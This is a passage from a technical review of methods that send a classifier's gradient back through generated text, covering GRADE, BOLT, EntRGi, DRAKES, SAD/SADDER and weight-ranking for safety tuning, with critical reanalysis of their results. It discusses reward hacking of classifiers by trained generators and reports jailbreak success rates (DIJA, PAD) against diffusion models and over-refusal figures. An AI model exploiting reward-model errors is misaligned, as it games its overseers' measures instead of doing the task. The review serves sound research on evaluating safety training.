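Some oscillation may also be worth keeping. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) investigates whether the benefits of quantisation-aware training come from oscillations, using a penalty that deliberately causes them. A benefit from oscillation could be consistent with Nagel and colleagues' results if oscillation helps early in training and is harmful near the end. Their best schedules suppress it only gradually, so that weights can still move between values early on.

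## Can a classifier's gradient be sent back through generated text?

Most tests of straight-through estimators used small image models. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applied the technique to a language model with about four billion parameters, using a classifier's gradient to adjust the model that wrote the text. The classifier rewarded positive sentiment in film reviews, which is only a stand-in for safety. A harm classifier would provide a gradient in the same way, but positive reviews are common in ordinary text, whereas a safety-tuned model should seldom produce harmful text.

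The method has two versions. Plain GRADE passes soft tokens to the classifier. GRADE-STE, which Nel recommends, uses straight-through Gumbel-softmax, so the classifier receives hard tokens.

### From the score back to the first word

GRADE-STE generates a text and differentiates through it in six steps:

1. The generator reads the prompt and computes logits for the next token.
2. Gumbel noise and a softmax with relaxation temperature τ turn the logits into a soft token.
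3. The largest entry becomes the hard token, and the straight-through formula combines the two into a vector y.
4. The generator multiplies y by its embedding table and takes the result as its next input.
5. After up to 64 tokens, the classifier multiplies the same vectors by its own embedding table and scores the text.
6. Backpropagation carries the derivative of the loss through the classifier and all the generation steps to the generator's parameters.

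The loss is the negative reward plus the usual KL penalty, with β = 0.1.

Because of step 4, the gradient covers the whole text. A token affects the score directly, as input to the classifier, and indirectly, as input to the generator when it produces every later token. For example, if a continuation opens with "Unfortunately", that word sounds negative and also makes negative words more likely afterwards. The gradient for the first token includes both effects because the vector y enters the generator with its surrogate derivative attached.

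The drawback is a long chain of derivatives. The first token's influence on the last can pass through any of the 62 tokens between them, and each one contributes another surrogate derivative to the product. A chain of 63 links would make the gradient about 400 times larger if every link multiplied it by 1.1, and would shrink it to about a thousandth of its size if every link multiplied it by 0.9.

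### A shared vocabulary

Step 5 works only if each position in y stands for the same token in both models. Nel meets this condition by building the classifier on the same base model as the generator, and acknowledges that this requirement rules out arbitrary external reward functions. For example, a developer could not directly use an existing harm classifier with a different vocabulary.

One workaround is to translate between the generator's vocabulary and the judge's. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a matrix that has a 1 wherever a generator token and a judge token decode to the same string, and a 0 everywhere else. A generator token with no exact match becomes a vector of zeros. For example, if "poisoning" is one token for the generator but two for the judge, the word disappears from the judge's input.

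Another solution is to train the classifier on the generator's own tokens, as researchers in speech synthesis have done. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) introduced DiffRO, which trains a language model that produces codes for sound instead of words. A recogniser takes these codes directly as input and predicts the original sentence. The reward is the log-probability it assigns to that sentence. According to *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025), the codes are hard Gumbel-softmax samples, as in GRADE-STE. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) combines the method with a KL penalty.

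### Memory and truncation

Nel puts the vocabulary at about 32,000 tokens, so the soft tokens for a text of 64 tokens hold about two million weights. GRADE-STE keeps only the 256 highest logits at each position, which leaves about 16,000 weights.

However, two million weights of two bytes each take up only four megabytes. Backpropagation also needs intermediate results from every layer at every generation step, and these probably take far more memory. Nel uses gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing these results during the backward pass instead of storing them, but takes extra time.

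The truncation also limits what the generator can learn from the classifier. During training, the generator never samples tokens outside the top 256, and their logits receive no direct gradient from the classifier. This probably matters little for sentiment, but a harmful answer might begin with one of these unlikely tokens, which a deployed generator could still produce if it samples from the full vocabulary.

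### The experiment

Nel trained the generator, Qwen3-4B, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. Each prompt was the opening of an IMDB film review, cut to at most 32 tokens. Training ran for 250 steps of 16 texts each, or 4,000 texts in total.

To build the classifier, Nel froze another copy of Qwen3-4B and trained a small output network on 5,000 reviews. It classified more than 90% of held-out reviews correctly. Nel used separate sets of reviews for training the classifier, training the generator, validation and the final test.

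The two rival methods were REINFORCE, with a moving average of past rewards as its baseline, and PPO, which reuses each batch several times and limits the size of each update.

| Method | Best validation reward | Test reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | 0.686 | 0.763 | about 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.654 | 0.617 | about 1 hour |
| Plain GRADE | 0.587 | 0.590 | about 2 hours |
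| PPO | 0.573 | 0.510 | about 1.5 hours |

GRADE-STE had the highest reward on both sets, but it led REINFORCE by only 0.032 in validation, compared with 0.146 in the test. Nel takes the rise from validation to test as a sign that the method learns features that transfer well. A simpler explanation is that GRADE-STE could have improved during the last 50 steps before the test, since validation took place every 100 steps. REINFORCE could have run for about 500 steps in the time GRADE-STE took for 250.

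Nel reports no repeated runs. The paper's significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, about 50 steps per method. They are evidence that these runs ended at different reward levels, but they cannot show how much the result would vary between runs.

Nel also reports no score for the untrained generator. REINFORCE's test reward of 0.617 is probably close to it, because the REINFORCE model's KL divergence from the reference model stayed near zero, which means its texts were distributed much like the untrained model's. If so, GRADE-STE raised the reward by about 0.15, plain GRADE did not raise it, and PPO made the texts less positive than before training. The 50% improvement over PPO that Nel emphasises would then be due in good part to an unsuccessful PPO run.

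### Is the gradient less noisy?

Nel attributes GRADE-STE's success to low gradient variance. In a supporting proposition, Nel claims that, under mild conditions on the reward, the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has higher variance than the REINFORCE gradient for the same objective.

The paper's own measurements contradict this. The reported gradient variance is 68.44 for plain GRADE, the version closest to the proposition, and 0.050 for REINFORCE. Nel suggests that a mismatch between soft and hard tokens during training caused the high variance. But plain GRADE uses soft tokens throughout training, so the long chain of derivatives is a more likely cause. Nel also reports exploding gradients for this version, with gradient norms occasionally above 200.

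The proposition is also false in general, and the two-token problem is a counterexample. At p = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the Gumbel-softmax estimate of the gradient with respect to the logit difference has a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with 0.13 for the score-function estimator without a baseline.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* finds no universal ranking of gradient estimators by variance, even for simple functions of a normally distributed variable x. For the function exp(−kx²), increasing k narrows the peak, which raises the variance of the estimator that differentiates through the sample but can lower the variance of the score-function estimator. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024) gives an upper bound on the variance of estimators that differentiate through the sample. The bound grows with the square of the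 function's steepest slope. A classifier reached through 64 generation steps can have very steep slopes, so the bound gives little assurance that the variance will be low.

The reported figure for GRADE-STE is only 0.003. Nel calls these figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another, and derives a reduction of "over 14×" from them. If they are standard deviations, the variance is lower by a factor of about 200.

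Comparing the noise of two estimators also requires the size of their average gradients, because an estimator that shrinks every gradient also shrinks its noise. In the two-token problem at p = 0.5 and τ = 2, straight-through Gumbel-softmax has a standard deviation of 0.11, slightly below the score-function estimator's 0.13. But its average gradient is only 0.011, while the true gradient is 0.025. Its noise is therefore about ten times its average gradient, compared with five times for the score-function estimator.

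The experiment used the AdamW optimiser, which largely cancels differences in scale by dividing each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. The generator therefore moves far when successive gradients point in similar directions. The generator trained with GRADE-STE moved much further from the reference model than the one trained with REINFORCE, which supports Nel's view that GRADE-STE's gradients were more consistent. But a biased estimator can be consistently wrong, as plain straight-through is in the two-token problem when harmful tokens are rare.

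### A temperature that hardly fell

Nel planned to lower τ from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, when τ was still about 1.82. The experiment therefore tests GRADE only at high relaxation temperatures. Nel's plot shows higher rewards at lower temperatures, but τ fell steadily during training, so the plot cannot separate the effect of temperature from that of further training.

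At such temperatures, a soft token is far from real text. For example, one of the 256 candidates might have a probability of 0.9, with the others sharing the rest in proportion to 1/rank. With τ = 2 and no noise, the most likely token gets a weight of only about 0.2, and the other 0.8 goes to unlikely tokens. In plain GRADE, both the generator and the classifier take such blends as input during training.

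This may explain why plain GRADE had a reward of about 0.35 in training but 0.590 in the test, where the generator produced ordinary hard tokens. GRADE-STE avoids the problem in the forward pass, although its backward pass still spreads the gradient over many unlikely tokens. The comparison shows that straight-through helps at a high τ, but it doesn't show which version would do better at a low τ.

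### What the reward leaves out

Nel puts GRADE-STE's KL divergence from the reference model at about 10 to 12. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be 1.0 to 1.2. If the reward is the classifier's probability of positive sentiment, it is at most 1, so reward minus penalty would be negative. The untrained model has no penalty and a reward of at least 0, so training would have made the generator worse by Nel's objective. This does not fit well with the steadily falling loss in the paper, so the plotted divergence may be on a different scale from the one in the loss.

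A much smaller change can raise the reward. Suppose the classifier gives every text either 0 or 1, and 60% of the untrained model's texts get a 1. A generator that wrote only those texts, in their original proportions, would have a perfect reward and a KL divergence from the untrained model of log(1/0.6), or about 0.5. If the reported 10 to 12 is on the same scale, much of the change in GRADE-STE's texts was not needed to make them positive.

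That change could have damaged the writing. Nel reports no measure of fluency or variety and no human ratings, so a dull or repetitive text could score as well as a good one. The same classifier supplied both the training signal and the test score. Separate data splits keep the generator from memorising the test prompts, but not from exploiting the classifier's errors.

*RRPO* (2025) identifies this kind of reward hacking as a critical weakness of DiffRO in speech synthesis, and tries to make the reward model more robust. Using the same classifier for training and evaluation is a problem in other work too. *Target Concrete Score Matching* (2025) fine-tuned a diffusion language model with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and also used that classifier as the main measure of success. By contrast, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered text with one classifier and evaluated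 it with another.

An earlier method, *BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023), also sends a classifier's gradient back through a whole generated text, but it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Instead, it adds an adjustable number to every logit at every position. At each position, it picks the token with the highest adjusted logit and feeds it back to the model to generate the next one. It then uses a straight-through gradient to update the adjustments and generates the text again, repeating this until the text satisfies the classifier or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

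On a sentiment task, the share of texts with the intended sentiment depended heavily on the judge:

| Method | Classifier used for steering | Separate classifier | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 95.78% | 80.12% | 56.7% |
| MuCola | 93.22% | 86.55% | 65.0% |
| Mix&Match | 96.09% | 84.98% | 33.9% |

Mix&Match scores highest with the steering classifier but lowest with human raters. It searches by repeated sampling and uses no classifier gradient, so optimising against a single classifier can inflate that classifier's score even when straight-through estimation isn't used. Without a second judge, we cannot tell how much of GRADE-STE's score of 0.763 reflects text that readers would find positive.

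### Gradients from classifiers of offensive text

Nel released the code, but nobody seems to have replicated the results independently, and the paper includes no test with a toxicity classifier. Earlier work on offensive text used much smaller generators or did not update the generator's weights.

*Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018) uses Gumbel-softmax to pass a style classifier's gradient to a generator that rewrites sentences, with the temperature τ falling towards zero during training. The paper describes the classifier as unstable in most cases and not enough to preserve a sentence's content, so it adds a language model and part-of-speech information to the training signal.

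Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, trained a small recurrent network to rewrite offensive posts from Twitter and Reddit. A classifier's loss pushed the output towards inoffensive language, while a second loss trained the network to reconstruct the original post. They trained everything by backpropagation but do not explain how the gradient passes through the chosen tokens, so their results provide little evidence for or against any particular estimator.

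The results show that a classifier's signal can reward text that is inoffensive but unnatural. On Twitter posts, a separate classifier judged 99.63% of the rewritten texts inoffensive, compared with 95.36% for an earlier system. But their perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model, was 162.75, compared with 90.97 for the earlier system. One common mistake was replacing swear words with "big" almost everywhere, as in "life is so big cheap to some people".

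Melnyk and colleagues then removed the reconstruction loss and the attention mechanism, both of which help the network copy words from the original. The classifier labelled 100% of this version's texts inoffensive, the best result of any version, but perplexity jumped to 751.56.

A KL penalty can serve a similar purpose to the reconstruction loss. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) trains GPT-2 on text labelled by toxicity instead of using a classifier's gradient. It found the penalty important for avoiding a model that was low in toxicity but wrote gibberish.

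BOLT is closer to how safety tuning would use a classifier's gradient. Liu, Khalifa and Wang tested it with a toxicity classifier on 1,000 prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. Their loss combined the classifier's score with a term for fluency under another language model. They evaluated the results with Perspective, an online toxicity scorer, instead of the classifier that steered the text.

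| Method | Average of the highest toxicity score per prompt | Perplexity | Rated toxic by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unsteered | 0.404 | 6.64 | not rated |
| COLD | 0.340 | 17.12 | 16.9% |
| MuCola | 0.309 | 35.09 | 16.0% |
| BOLT | 0.265 | 12.77 | 15.5% |

The gradient made toxic text less common, as scored by Perspective, but almost doubled the perplexity. People who compared steered text from three methods rated BOLT's the most fluent in 51% of cases. They saw hardly any difference in toxicity between the methods and did not rate unsteered text, so we can't tell from their ratings how much toxicity BOLT removed.

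A biased gradient is also less dangerous in BOLT than in GRADE-STE. BOLT runs the classifier on each text again after every update, so a step in the wrong direction may only add another round, and a text that still fails after the last round is easy to identify. GRADE-STE changes the generator's weights once for all future prompts and does not check the texts that the trained generator produces.

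## Should the classifier read soft tokens, hard tokens or a mixture?

BOLT and GRADE-STE give the classifier hard tokens, while plain GRADE gives it soft tokens. Researchers have compared these options most directly in diffusion language models, where each generation step can use either kind or a mixture.

### How a diffusion model writes text

Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a text in which every position holds a special mask token, and replaces the masks over many steps. Each step works as follows:

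1. The network reads the whole partly masked text and computes token probabilities for every masked position.
2. A fixed rule selects a few of these positions. LLaDA and Dream, two open models with about eight and seven billion parameters, select the ones where the prediction is most certain.
3. The model samples a token for each selected position and normally keeps it for good. The other positions stay masked, and the next step predicts them again.

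Certainty here means low entropy. If q_k is the probability of token k, the entropy is H(q) = −Σ q_k log q_k. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, and log K if all K tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

Reward guidance steers this process without changing the model's weights. Before the model samples, a reward model scores the text, and a few gradient steps adjust the logits at the masked positions to raise the score. The negated score of a harm classifier could serve as the reward. The gradient runs only from the reward model to the current logits, so guidance avoids the long chain of derivatives in GRADE-STE.

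A reward model needs a complete text, but most positions are still masked early in generation, so guidance has to fill them with provisional content from the model's uncertain predictions.

### Two kinds of error

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout et al., 2026) compares two ways of filling a masked position. The expectation method supplies the average embedding, e_soft = Σ q_k E_k, where q_k is the probability of token k and E_k is the reward model's embedding of it. This is a soft token without Gumbel noise. Anchored Posterior Sampling (APS) samples a token from q and supplies its embedding, e_hard, but differentiates as if the input had been e_soft, which makes it a plain straight-through estimator. *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Rout, Lugmayr et al., 2025) developed APS mainly for restoring and editing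 images, but also reports a gain of up to 21.99% with a diffusion language model.

Tejaswi and colleagues define an error for each method, both measured as distances between embeddings:

- The vocabulary error is the distance from the reward model's input to the nearest real token. It is zero for APS. The reward model saw only real tokens in training, so its response to a distant blend may be unreliable.
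- The approximation error is the distance from the reward model's input to e_soft. It is zero for the expectation method. With APS, the gradient comes from e_hard, but the update applies to the probabilities behind e_soft.

The expectation method's vocabulary error and the approximation error of APS both tend to grow with entropy. For example, suppose all token embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If n tokens are equally likely, both errors are √(1 − 1/n), which is 0 for one token, 0.71 for two and almost 1 for a thousand.

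### Weighting by entropy

Tejaswi and colleagues propose a mixture, called EntRGi, with a separate weight w for each position:

e = e_soft + sg(w(e_hard − e_soft)).

The mixture's value is (1 − w)e_soft + w·e_hard, and it has the same derivative as e_soft. Setting w = 0 gives the expectation method, and w = 1 gives APS.

If d is the distance between e_hard and e_soft, the approximation error of the mixture is w·d. The vocabulary error is at most (1 − w)·d, because e_hard is a real token and lies that far from the mixture. Since w·d and (1 − w)·d add up to d, reducing one raises the other.

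At low entropy, d is usually small, so a blend stays close to a real token and a small w nearly removes the approximation error. At high entropy, d is large and a small w would leave the input far from every real token. The weight should therefore rise with entropy, and Tejaswi and colleagues choose

w = H(q)/log K,

which runs from 0 to 1. Their argument would fit any weight that rises with entropy, so this formula is a convenient choice and not the only possible one.

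With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log K is about 10.8. Under the same simplified embeddings, the formula gives:

| Prediction | Entropy | w | Approximation error, APS → EntRGi | Vocabulary error, expectation → EntRGi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, likelier token sampled | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.14 → 0.004 | 0.14 → 0.14 |
| Uncertain: 1,000 equally likely tokens | 6.9 | 0.64 | 1.00 → 0.64 | 1.00 → 0.36 |
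| Tied: two equally likely tokens | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.71 → 0.05 | 0.71 → 0.66 |

The formula suits the first two positions better than the third. A tie between two tokens has only 6% of the maximum entropy, so the mixture is almost entirely soft, even though the blend is far from both tokens. A generator that is equally likely to begin an answer or a refusal would produce such a tie.

### What the two distances leave out

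Tejaswi and colleagues conclude that EntRGi strictly improves on APS at every entropy level. Their conclusion assumes that the reward model's score for a blend stays close to its score for the nearest real token when the distance between the two is small, and that the gap between the scores grows steadily with distance.

There are two reasons to doubt this assumption. A reward model's score for a blend depends on the blend's direction from a token as well as its distance, so two blends equally far from the token can have very different scores. The assumption is also about scores, but guidance uses their slopes, which can differ between reward models that give every real token the same score.

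A vocabulary error of zero does not guarantee realistic text either, because APS samples each position independently. Suppose the model considers "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely for two masked positions. Half of the sampled drafts will contain "New Angeles" or "Los York". Every token is real, but the reward model has probably seen few texts like these.

Neither distance measures bias against the true objective. In the two-token problem, EntRGi evaluates the slope of (z − 0.45)² at (1 − w)p + wz, where z is the sampled token. Since z averages p, the gradient estimate averages 2p − 0.9 for every w, as with plain straight-through. For every quadratic score, the expectation method, APS and EntRGi have the same average gradient and so the same bias. The weight only changes the noise, which is zero for the expectation method and largest for APS.

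A blend can help with other scores, such as the saturated classifier described earlier, sigmoid(20(z − 0.5)), which gives APS almost no gradient. If the two tokens are equally likely, EntRGi evaluates the slope near the midpoint, where it is about 4.5. This has the right sign but is larger than the true difference of about 1. At p = 0.01, the blend is close to the harmless token and the slope is only about 0.001. Soft tokens could therefore produce a useful gradient from a saturated classifier while the two tokens have similar probabilities, but not once harmful tokens are rare.

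### Scores with guidance

Tejaswi and colleagues tested guidance on Dream and LLaDA with four Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from Reward-Bench-2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which cover skills such as following instructions, factual accuracy and safety. Each method generated four texts of up to 128 tokens per prompt, and the guided methods took three gradient steps per token. Best-of-N, the comparison without guidance, kept the text with the highest reward among its four.

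The table shows the reward for the best of Dream's four texts, using a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model and a sampling temperature of 0.7. The last column shows the average score across the three collections from LMUnit, a separate judge that rates texts from 1 to 5.

| Method | Reward-Bench-2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | LMUnit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 2.99 | 1.65 | 5.11 | 4.03 |
| Expectation | 3.95 | 2.30 | 5.45 | 4.07 |
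| APS | 3.62 | 1.87 | 5.11 | 4.05 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 | 2.44 | 5.70 | 4.09 |

EntRGi beat APS on all three collections. Its lead over the expectation method was generally smaller, and it scored slightly lower than that method on Reward-Bench-2. The expectation method also beat APS on all three, although its inputs were the furthest from real tokens, so distance from real tokens does not seem to have been the main obstacle here. LMUnit's scores differed by less than a tenth of a point.

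At a sampling temperature of 0.1, APS overtook the expectation method on the best of four texts, scoring 4.72 against 3.33 on RM-Bench, for example. But its average text scored slightly lower, at 2.46 against 2.59. APS probably did better on the best of four because its texts varied more, since its random hard tokens steer each one differently. Best-of-N had the highest average on RM-Bench, 3.02, so guidance made the average text worse by the reward model's own scores.

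An experiment with other weights partly supports the entropy rule. On Reward-Bench-2, the average reward was 2.20 with the entropy weight, 1.79 with the reversed weight, 1 − H(q)/log K, and 1.99 with weights based on the distance between the hard and soft embeddings. But the expectation method, which uses no hard tokens, reached 2.23. The results favour soft tokens where the model is confident, but are weaker evidence that hard tokens help elsewhere.

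The gradient steps also take time. In a speed test on 32 prompts, EntRGi with three gradient steps ran at about half the speed of best-of-four sampling. With one step, it matched that speed. Its best text then scored higher than that of best-of-four sampling with the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model (2.64 against 2.49), but lower with the smallest one (1.77 against 1.89). Its average text scored higher with both reward models.

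More gradient steps can exploit the reward model's errors. Tejaswi and colleagues found three or four steps reliable and describe a collapse in LMUnit's scores beyond four. But on RM-Bench with the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, the score fell only from 4.14 at four steps to 4.05 at five.

EntRGi also had the highest best-of-four reward in all six comparisons with LLaDA, whose vocabulary differs from the reward models' vocabularies. About half of LLaDA's tokens have no match in those vocabularies, and guidance replaced them with zeros, which carries the risk of hidden words described earlier. None of these results shows how often the guided texts were unsafe, and only one of the five questions behind LMUnit's score concerns harm.

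### From guided texts to new weights

Because guidance has to run again for every text, Tejaswi and colleagues propose RGRL (Reward Guided Reinforcement Learning), which trains the diffusion model on its own guided texts. For each prompt, the current model generates four texts with guidance, and training then raises the model's estimated log-probability of producing them. The surrogate gradient only influences which texts the model generates. The weight update uses these texts as fixed training data, so no gradient passes from the reward model to the weights.

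The paper compares RGRL with diffu-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion language models that uses only the score of each finished text. Training lasted 500 steps for both methods, with three independent runs. The largest gain was 0.90 reward points, for Dream on prompts from the WildChat-IF collection, and this is the paper's headline 70% improvement. The largest gain for LLaDA was 0.52 points, and gains were smaller on prompts where the initial reward was higher. Since these rewards have no natural zero and can be negative, the difference in points is more informative than the percentage.

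RGRL learned more per training step but was faster in elapsed time in only one of four settings. The evaluation used the same 0.6-billion-parameter reward model that guided the texts, and reported the average reward of the texts generated in parallel. If these are the guided training texts, part of the gain comes from guidance during generation and would disappear when the trained model writes without it.

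An earlier method, DRAKES, does send the reward's gradient to the weights. Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, designed it mainly for DNA and proteins. At every denoising step, DRAKES replaces the sampled token with a Gumbel-softmax vector and passes that vector to the next step. It then backpropagates from the reward on the final sequence through these steps. DRAKES can also use hard tokens in the forward pass.

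This brings back the long chain of derivatives, which Wang and colleagues shorten by sending the gradient through only the last generation steps. For DNA sequences generated in 128 steps, extending the gradient from the last 50 steps to the last 75 lowered the sequences' predicted activity from 5.61 to 4.61 and used more memory.

The loss includes a KL penalty. In the protein experiment, when training left out the penalty, the reward model used for evaluation predicted that every sequence would be stable, compared with 86.4% with the penalty. But only 34.1% of the sequences were predicted to fold into the intended shape, compared with 91.8% with the penalty.

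Wang and colleagues also ran a small test on toxic text. They trained a diffusion model with 130 million parameters to write 20 tokens at a time. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and they sent its gradient through the last five of 20 steps. The average score, where higher means less toxic, rose from 7.00 to 10.04. A guidance method that left the weights unchanged reached 9.82. They don't report scores from a second classifier or a measure of fluency for this test, so the higher score could partly reflect the kind of over-optimisation seen with proteins.

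### Safety guidance without a reward gradient

Guidance can also avoid the choice between soft and hard tokens by not using a classifier to read the draft. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, introduced such a method, called SAD. It compares the partly written text with 500 to 1,000 unsafe reference texts and computes a weighted average of their tokens at each position, giving more weight to closer matches. If p is the model's probability vector and u this unsafe average, SAD replaces p with

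p + c(p − u),

where c sets the strength. For example, suppose the model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.6, while the unsafe average gives it 0.9. With c = 0.5, the new probability is 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.45.

In theory, the right value of c produces exactly the distribution of safe texts. Computing that value would require comparing the draft with nearly all the training data, so SAD uses an approximation with a tuned constant. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the approximation removes the theoretical safety guarantee.

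The paper's own method, SADDER, compares the model's activations at each position with the average activations for harmful and for safe responses, and applies the SAD correction only where the harmful average is closer. Both SAD and SADDER use ordinary forward passes, without a reward gradient, and leave the model's weights unchanged.

Yusuf and colleagues had LLaDA's base model continue 600 unsafe prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 600 from BeaverTails, and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the continuations. In the table, the warm-up version applies full SAD for the first eight steps and then becomes selective, and CSD edits the model's activations directly. The perplexities are for continuations of the harmful prompts.

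| Method | RealToxicityPrompts: unsafe | Perplexity | BeaverTails: unsafe | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.6% | 21.1 | 38.6% | 20.6 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 29.3 | 27.1% | 35.1 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 42.1 | 29.9% | 34.6 |
| SADDER with warm-up | 31.2% | 31.6 | 24.4% | 36.9 |
| CSD | 22.4% | 225 | 15.6% | 487 |
| Best of eight texts | 19.0% | 20.5 | 18.6% | 24.2 |

SAD and SADDER reduced unsafe text, but about a quarter to a third of the continuations were still unsafe. Choosing the best of eight texts worked better and barely affected fluency, but it required generating eight times as much text. On Dream, full SAD had lower unsafe rates than either version of SADDER. The comparison did not include EntRGi or APS, so it is unknown whether reward gradients would reduce unsafe text further.

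The advantage of best-of-N also depends on the model. Yusuf and colleagues tested two diffusion models, UDLM and Duo, that use no masks and can change any token at any step. On UDLM, SADDER lowered the unsafe rate from 68.5% to 45.9%, while best-of-N did not lower it. On Duo, best-of-eight reached 33.1%, lower than SAD or SADDER at any strength tested.

Deliberate attacks were harder to stop. One attack, DIJA, mixes fixed harmful text with masks for the model to fill. On Dream's instruction-tuned version, SADDER lowered DIJA's success rate only from 82.0% to 77.7% on the HarmBench judge, and the share of responses Llama Guard flagged as unsafe rose slightly, from 80.7% to 81.7%. The two judges' results differed much more for DiffuGuard, a method that repairs suspicious parts of the text. With DiffuGuard, the attack success rate was 33.3% on the HarmBench judge, but Llama Guard flagged 84.0%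 of the responses. Their perplexity was 537, so many were probably hardly readable.

SADDER with warm-up lowered the success rate of another attack, PAD, from 51.7% to 42.7%, and the share of responses that Llama Guard rated unsafe fell by a similar amount. With the settings used against DIJA, the same version refused 17.9% of harmless requests, compared with 55.5% without guidance. But on similar requests that were unsafe, the share of harmful responses rose from 0% to 6.9%.

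## Does such training make harmful outputs rarer?

Researchers mostly use three measures of how often a generator produces harmful text:

- **Attack success rate.** The share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer, according to a stated judge. Tests usually draw one answer per request, or a few.
- **Expected maximum toxicity.** The model continues each prompt 25 times and a classifier scores every continuation. The measure is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts.
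- **Probability of toxicity.** The share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

The two toxicity measures come from the 2020 RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, and *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) still reports both. They normally use Perspective, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. A score of 0.7 therefore means that a text is more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.5, not that it is more abusive.

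When toxic outputs are common, halving their rate has little effect on the probability of at least one toxic text in 25 samples. If each continuation has a 10% chance of being toxic, that probability is 93%, and halving the chance to 5% lowers it only to 72%. Halving the chance from 1% to 0.5% lowers the probability from 22% to 12%, which is close to half.

### Ranking weights with a judge's gradient

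*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, by Qi, Wu and colleagues, comes closest to a large safety experiment with a surrogate gradient. The method sends a safety judge's gradient through generated text, but uses it to select weights and not to train them:

1. The generator answers harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench, with a Gumbel-softmax vector for each token.
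2. The projection matrix described earlier translates these vectors into the vocabulary of the judge, Llama Guard 3.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the judge's probability that the answer is safe back to every weight.
4. Each weight gets a score, |σ × gradient|, called its Expected Safety Impact.

Here σ is a standard deviation computed from the finished model and used to estimate how far the weight is likely to move in training. A single weight in one finished model has only one value, so σ presumably describes the group of weights it belongs to. As a check, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top-ranked weights, and this made the models far less safe than adding the same noise to randomly chosen weights.

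A surrogate gradient can be accurate enough to rank weights but not to train them, because the ranking score ignores the gradient's sign. In the two-token problem, every weight affects the loss only through the probability p, so a biased derivative with respect to p multiplies all the weights' gradients by the same wrong factor. The ranking stays the same even if that factor is negative. A long text involves many token choices, each with its own error, and these errors can change the ranking. Still, a gradient that would move training in the wrong direction might rank weights well, so a good ranking is weak evidence that the gradient could train a generator.

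### Training the selected weights on safe data

Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET) uses the judge's gradient only to select which weights to train. It trains the top-ranked 1% on safe examples, using the ordinary pre-training loss, and freezes the rest. The examples come from two data sets. CB-Safety pairs harmful requests with refusals, and R1-Safety adds written reasoning to the safe answers.

Qi and colleagues applied SET to three models that had had no safety training, using eight examples per step for 100 steps. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first on HarmBench and then on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests.

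| Model and training data | Before | SET | All weights trained | Random 1% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CB-Safety | 72.4 / 77.2 | 7.2 / 20.1 | 6.0 / 18.7 | 61.2 / 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R1-Safety | 72.4 / 77.2 | 20.3 / 26.5 | 18.9 / 25.0 | 60.8 / 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CB-Safety | 55.1 / 67.6 | 4.1 / 10.1 | 2.9 / 8.9 | 46.2 / 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, R1-Safety | 55.1 / 67.6 | 7.4 / 14.7 | 5.8 / 13.2 | 47.3 / 59.8 |
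| Llama 3 8B, CB-Safety | 41.2 / 62.5 | 5.2 / 14.3 | 4.0 / 12.9 | 32.7 / 55.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, R1-Safety | 41.2 / 62.5 | 7.4 / 19.1 | 5.9 / 17.6 | 34.8 / 55.6 |

The abstract claims a reduction of over 50%. The twelve reductions range from 66% to 93% in relative terms, and seven of them exceed 50 percentage points.

Training all the weights on the same data did better in every case, by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The safe examples are therefore enough to produce the safety gain, and with the ranking, training only 1% of the weights achieves nearly all of it. But full training lowered scores on tests of maths, general knowledge and coding, while SET left them almost unchanged.

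It is unclear how much of this benefit comes from the surrogate gradient, because the SET experiments include no version that differs only in ranking weights by the ordinary gradient of the log-probability. The score-function estimator could also have provided an unbiased estimate of the judge's gradient. Harmful samples would not have been too rare for it, since these untuned models gave harmful answers to 41% to 77% of requests.

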